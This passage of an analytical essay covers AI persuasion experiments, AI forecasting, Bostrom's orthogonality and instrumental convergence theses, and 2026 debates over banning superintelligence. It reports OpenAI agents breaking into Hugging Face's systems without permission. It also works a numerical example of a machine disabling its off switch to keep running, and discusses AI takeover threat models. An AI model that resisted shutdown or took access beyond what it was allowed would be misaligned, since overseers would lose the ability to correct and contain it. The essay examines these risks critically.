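A system without a body or legal rights would probably have to act through people, so its skill at persuasion matters a great deal. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

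In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned partners at random and did not tell participants whether theirs was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers measured how many more points each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversations did.

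| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

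The researchers then brought back 43 debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could talk to the AI, see its instructions, and find out what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could have been chance.

Slowing the AI down had a much clearer effect. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. So the AI apparently won by supplying more information, and the experiment gives little reason to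 think it understood people better than the debaters did.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversations, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

These results contradict the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text. They don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little. The human persuaders also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of teams with tools. A canvasser who could send AI-written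 messages would presumably do about as well as the AI.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the change last. Outside an experiment, people may refuse to talk to a stranger for 14 minutes, or may trust a friend more. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI has not happened.

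Scale could make up for some of this. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. A system able to run 10,000 conversations at once could match that in 15 minutes.

### Forecasting tournaments

AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that the models could pass them by the middle of 2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that, on its own questions, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

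The systems read the news and look for relevant data roughly as people do, but much faster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take its author, an experienced forecaster, a week. To answer one question, a system from the company Preseen read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board. The author works with Preseen, but he describes the tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests against people. Winning one tournament takes luck as well as skill, although luck less convincingly explains three of the top five places.

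*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have refuted or soon will. For forecasting, this judgment was still premature in autumn 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, and AI systems could match superforecasters without proving them wrong. But if the systems keep improving at close to this rate, the prediction will probably fail. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to remain bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions, according to Prospect. Tournaments provide little evidence about this because such events seldom happen while a tournament is running.

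Better forecasting could bring larger gains than a comparison with weather might suggest. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. So among people, skill can extend the range of a political forecast fivefold, and nobody knows how much further it could go.

Betting also provides some evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case, and reporters would not have covered people who lost a similar amount. The company FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the cup, had made a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 since June.

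A planner needs a different kind of forecast, one that predicts what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at questions with an "if" in them. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

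Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead a planner. Suppose a central bank usually cuts interest rates sharply when it sees trouble coming. Trouble comes in 20% of years. The bank cuts rates in 90% of those years and in 10% of the others. In a year of trouble, a cut lowers the chance of a recession from 60% to 40%, and in a normal year from 10% to 5%. The cut helps in both cases. But the chance of a recession in years with a cut is

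(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 29%

while in years without one it is about 11%. A forecaster could report both figures accurately, and a planner who took them as advice would stop cutting rates. To plan well, a system has to know what causes what, which is much closer to understanding than a tournament score is.

### Access without permission

A system would need more than persuasion and forecasting to gain power, since Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about access would still apply to a brilliant forecaster that nobody had connected to anything. OpenAI's agents partly answered that argument in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Slow adoption by hospitals and governments offers little protection against a system that can take access for itself, so people have to rely on computer security in such cases.

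The break-in fell far short of a takeover. To have Bostrom's hacking superpower, a system must be more capable than all the world's defenders combined, and here people discovered the intrusion and intervened. Hacking also suits present systems unusually well, because an agent can make thousands of attempts with little effort and find out immediately whether one has worked. An agent trying to take control of a factory or an army would have fewer chances to learn from failure and would need the cooperation of many more people.

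## Would greater understanding make a system good, and should it be built?

A system able to take power would be less frightening if its understanding also made it good. Socrates held that nobody knowingly does wrong. If he was right, a machine that understood the world better than people do might treat people better than they treat one another. Bostrom (2012) thinks nobody should count on this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he argues that a mind's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what it wants.

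### The orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, or to make as many paper clips as possible.

In this argument, intelligence is skill at planning and finding ways to achieve goals, which is useful whatever the goals are. A chess program looks ahead, scores each position it could reach, and picks the move that leads to the best one. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will pick moves that lead to a loss, but it will look ahead just as well as before.

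Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which nobody could build. He also argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals.

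The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so we can infer little from it about which ones people are likely to make. A programmer can change how a chess program scores positions without changing how it searches for moves, or the reverse. Nobody can do that with a language model, because the same training on human writing shapes both its abilities and whatever goals it has. Such a system might end up with goals much like ours or a distorted version of them. The thesis removes one reason to expect a good result without being a reason to expect a bad one.

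### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that stays in existence, keeps its present goals, and gains knowledge and resources.

Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. Its overall chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If it can disable the switch, but the effort lowers its chance of finishing to 85%, it still does better by disabling it. This is true even if the machine has no fear of death. But if its goal were to finish the task only for as long as people wanted it to, disabling the switch would not help. The convergence of different goals on resisting shutdown therefore depends on those goals leaving out whether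 people want the machine to continue, and a designer could try to include that condition.

Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might change its final goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, or because it wanted to become more compassionate.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is sceptical of predictions that rest on this reasoning. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about them turn out to be wrong. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström answers in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody denies the complications, and that Amodei should explain why they would make the outcome better for people. Häggström is right that experience alone isn't an argument. But Amodei's remark counts against treating convergence as a forecast about a particular system, since the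 thesis only describes what a capable planner would have reason to do.

### Moral truths that move whoever sees them

To show that a mind with enough understanding would be good, someone who agrees with Socrates has to defend four claims:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone happens to want.
2. A mind that understood enough would come to know them.
3. Anyone who fully grasps a moral truth has some motivation to act on it.
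4. This motivation would outweigh the mind's other goals.

Even then, people would be safe only if the moral truths favoured leaving them alive and free.

Bostrom takes no position on the first claim, because his thesis can still be true if any of the others is false. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, which contradicts the third claim. Bostrom finds this view helpful but doesn't rely on it. Even if moral beliefs motivate, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them. It might also be very good at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. Or its makers might have built it so differently from a human mind that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

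Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and that people trying to foresee what a machine will do should care about how well it plans.

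*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom's answers to his critics rely on the idea of final goals that are both overwhelming and stable. Most people don't have goals like that. Their aims compete, and sometimes change when they think hard about them. A machine with a similar mixture of aims might be open to moral argument. The possibility of a machine with one fixed, overriding goal is enough to support Bostrom's thesis, but not enough to support a prediction.

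Human behaviour offers a little evidence about the fourth claim. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails, and found that the ethicists behaved no better overall. This suggests that if moral knowledge motivates people at all, other motives easily outweigh it, though perhaps ethicists don't understand morality much better than their colleagues do.

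Bostrom suggests that a machine might lack the faculty for moral facts. If there is a fact about why cruelty is wrong, a machine that could not grasp it would understand the world less well than people do in one important respect, even if it were more intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Someone who believes in moral facts could therefore argue that a mind with complete understanding would be good. But that would not protect people from a machine that lacked moral understanding and could still plan better than everyone.

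### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise requires general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to fixed goals. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from them.

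A defender of the argument could use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Designing better AI, hacking and planning all consist of finding means to ends, so a machine could in principle excel at them without questioning its goals. It would need to understand human morality to predict what people would do, but it could model their values without sharing them, as a historian can explain a religion she doesn't believe in. The defender could also accept that the machine might reflect on its goals. By Bostrom's reasoning, an agent considering a change to its goals will judge the change by its current goals and usually decide against it.

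These replies make the argument consistent, but they give its defenders more to prove. The human mind is our only example of a mind that can act effectively in every field, and it does question its goals. Nobody has shown that an equally broad machine could work without the ability to question its goals, or that it would always judge new goals by its old ones, since people don't always do so.

### Letting the machine work out what is right

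In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether people could make use of a machine's better understanding of morality. They would describe a way of finding the right values and leave the machine to carry it out, because he thinks they would probably get the values wrong if they wrote them down themselves. He calls this approach indirect normativity and discusses three versions.

The simplest is moral rightness, giving the machine the goal of doing whatever is morally right. If people are mistaken about ethics, as they have often been in the past, the machine would not be stuck with their mistakes. Bostrom sees several dangers. Philosophers disagree about what "morally right" means, so designers might build in the wrong meaning. There might be no moral facts for the machine to find. And if there are, what is right could be terrible for us. If pleasure is the only thing of value, for example,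 the machine might have to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom remarks that it could leave people the Milky Way and still have about a hundred billion galaxies to use, but a machine that had to do the best possible thing would not make even that exception.

Under a milder version, moral permissibility, the machine would do what people want as long as that is not morally wrong. People could keep their galaxy if morality allows them to decline such a sacrifice. Bostrom worries that morality might not allow it, and that this version still depends on a concept nobody has defined. He therefore sketches an instruction under which the machine would also shut itself down if moral permission turned out to make no sense.

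The third version is Yudkowsky's, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act only where those wishes agreed. This proposal does not depend on there being moral facts. It might also give rival groups less reason to fight over the machine, since each could expect its improved wishes to count. But someone has to decide whose wishes count, whether to include children or animals, and how much agreement is enough. People's wishes might never converge, however much they learned, or they might converge on something wicked, which the machine would then do.

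Under all three proposals, people would have to trust moral conclusions that they might be unable to check. A machine might say that some common practice is a grave wrong, as reformers once said of slavery. If no one could follow its reasoning, people could not tell whether it had made a moral discovery or its program was faulty. Bostrom suggests that the designers might preview the result before letting the machine act on it, but this would help only if they could judge what they saw.

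### A prohibition with two conditions

Tegmark wants people to stop trying to build a superintelligence because nobody knows how to give one good goals. In October 2025 his Future of Life Institute sponsored a public call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, governments should not allow development until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

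The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* targets only systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which excludes most AI. It contrasts these systems with AI tools that could bring health and prosperity. Tens of thousands of people, including Prince Harry, have signed it.

The one-sentence statement can attract signatories who agree on little else. But it doesn't specify which scientists would have to agree, how to measure public support, when work on a powerful tool becomes work on superintelligence, or how enforcement would work. Supporters can answer that people often agree on a principle before working out the law.

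### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make the dangers of superintelligence a serious subject, so his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) surprised many readers. He argues that building superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, not like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might cure ageing and most diseases.

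He considers only the interests of people who are alive now. On average they have about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it at once gives people more expected years than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

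People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the risk of launching now, r the rate at which research reduces it, m<sub>0</sub> the yearly risk of death before launch, and m<sub>1</sub> the yearly risk after a successful one. The wait that gives people the most expected years is

t = (1/r) ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

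Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. With m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400, the best wait is 8.1 months. Other waiting times, put into the same model, give these results:

| Wait | Risk at launch | Expected years of life per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 |
| 8.1 months | 18.6% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 1,094 |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 1,023 |

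The best waiting time is barely better than slightly shorter or longer ones. Waiting five years reduces each person's expected years of life by 2.4% and the chance of extinction by more than a third. Anyone who thinks extinction is even slightly worse than the loss of those years would choose to wait longer.

The result is also very sensitive to the death rate. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year from the start. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly one in 134 people, which is lower than the model's rate because most people alive now are not yet old. With that rate in the formula, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. Allowing for the aging of today's population would shorten it somewhat, but it would still be far longer than Bostrom's answer.

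The highest risk worth taking also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, when the risk is 50% and research does nothing to reduce it, this discounting changes the advice from launching as soon as possible to never launching.

Using more elaborate models, Bostrom adds that safety research may go fastest just after a powerful system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment, typically for some months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military projects, require a dangerous amount of surveillance, or become permanent. He says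 his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Both writers would accept a delay, but they disagree about when. Tegmark's institute wants development to stop until scientists agree that it is safe to continue. Bostrom thinks scientists may learn most of what they need only by studying a finished system. But a pause between building a system and releasing it protects people only if the system stays contained, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which is a reason to side with Tegmark.

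### Objections to the surgery comparison

A patient agrees to surgery, but Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper on superintelligence. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He doesn't require everyone's agreement, because that would amount to a ban. Tegmark's institute similarly requires public support. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live for a thousand years.

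His other main complaint is that the model leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. Replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that, all things considered, he doesn't believe only existing people matter, but that this view could form part of a more plausible one and is worth working out separately. Some commenters found this hard to reconcile with his wording, since he presents the surgery comparison as simply the right one. They have a point, because a reader could easily mistake a conclusion that depends on one moral assumption for general advice.

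Other commenters said that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. Including these would lower the risk worth taking. Another asked why Bostrom treats medical research without superintelligence as a side issue. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. Narrower AI might speed up that progress, which could give people many of the benefits of superintelligence without the greatest danger.

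### What people would have left to do

The bargain is attractive only if the extra centuries are worth living. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would do in a world where machines did everything better. Losing paid work is the smaller part of the problem, since people could fill their time with hobbies, exercise and children. But much of what people do outside work also has a practical purpose. Nobody would need to go to the gym if a pill kept everyone fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into people's brains.

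Bostrom still thinks that life could be good. People could enjoy experiences for their own sake and set themselves goals that require their own effort, as climbers do when they walk up a mountain that has a cable car. They would also have some purposes they didn't need to invent. For example, if a woman has promised to visit her grandmother's grave, a machine cannot keep the promise for her. Häggström suspects that most readers will still recoil from Bostrom's scenarios.

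Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0*. In one of them, a benevolent AI rules the world and divides it into sectors for people with different tastes. In the sector for people who love knowledge, the AI teaches them anything they are able to learn, or leads them close to a beautiful idea and lets them enjoy finding it themselves. They could understand a great deal but would never be the first to do so. In other futures, the AI keeps people much as a zoo keeps animals, or replaces them. Tegmark suggests that people should stop taking pride in being the most intelligent beings and value their capacity for experience instead, and he proposes renaming the species *Homo sentiens*.

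How much people would lose depends on what they valued about knowing things. Students enjoy proving theorems that others proved centuries ago, and chess is still popular although no person can beat the best programs. A mathematician who has spent twelve years trying to be the first to prove a theorem has more to lose. If the gap in understanding were only practical, people could spend long lives learning what machines had found, but if people couldn't understand some of those findings even in principle, they would have to accept answers they could use but never understand.

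### The dispute in late 2026

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause the development of advanced AI until the department had rules in place. Under the bill, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

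The bill goes further than Tegmark's statement, which would let governments lift the ban once its two conditions were met. It also defines superintelligence much more broadly than Bostrom does. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court might have to decide whether GPT-6 Astra already met that definition. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Outside estimates suggest GPT-4 had passed that level by 2023.

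In September the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders planned to reintroduce it in January. President Trump, who had resisted sweeping regulation, could still veto it. The bill would also require the government to seek agreements with other countries. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* suggests this could be among the bill's hardest tasks, since the administration sees AI as a race America has to win.

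Two days after the Riemann proof was announced, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports him as saying that what models still lacked was "no longer intelligence" but specialised know-how, practical connections and experiments, and that AI might soon advance nearly every field faster than people could understand or monitor. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as saying that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Wang called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable, but he did not ask for a ban, and he works for a company that is competing to build such systems. His warning is therefore weak evidence about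 how close superintelligence is, but it shows that the worry had spread to people whose employers had reason to play it down.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this fear is misplaced. They argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if that single safeguard failed. They would rather governments made institutions such as hospitals, banks and elections better able to withstand many kinds of misuse and accident. Those measures would be useful whether or not superintelligence is close, but they would probably not stop the kind of system Wang describes.
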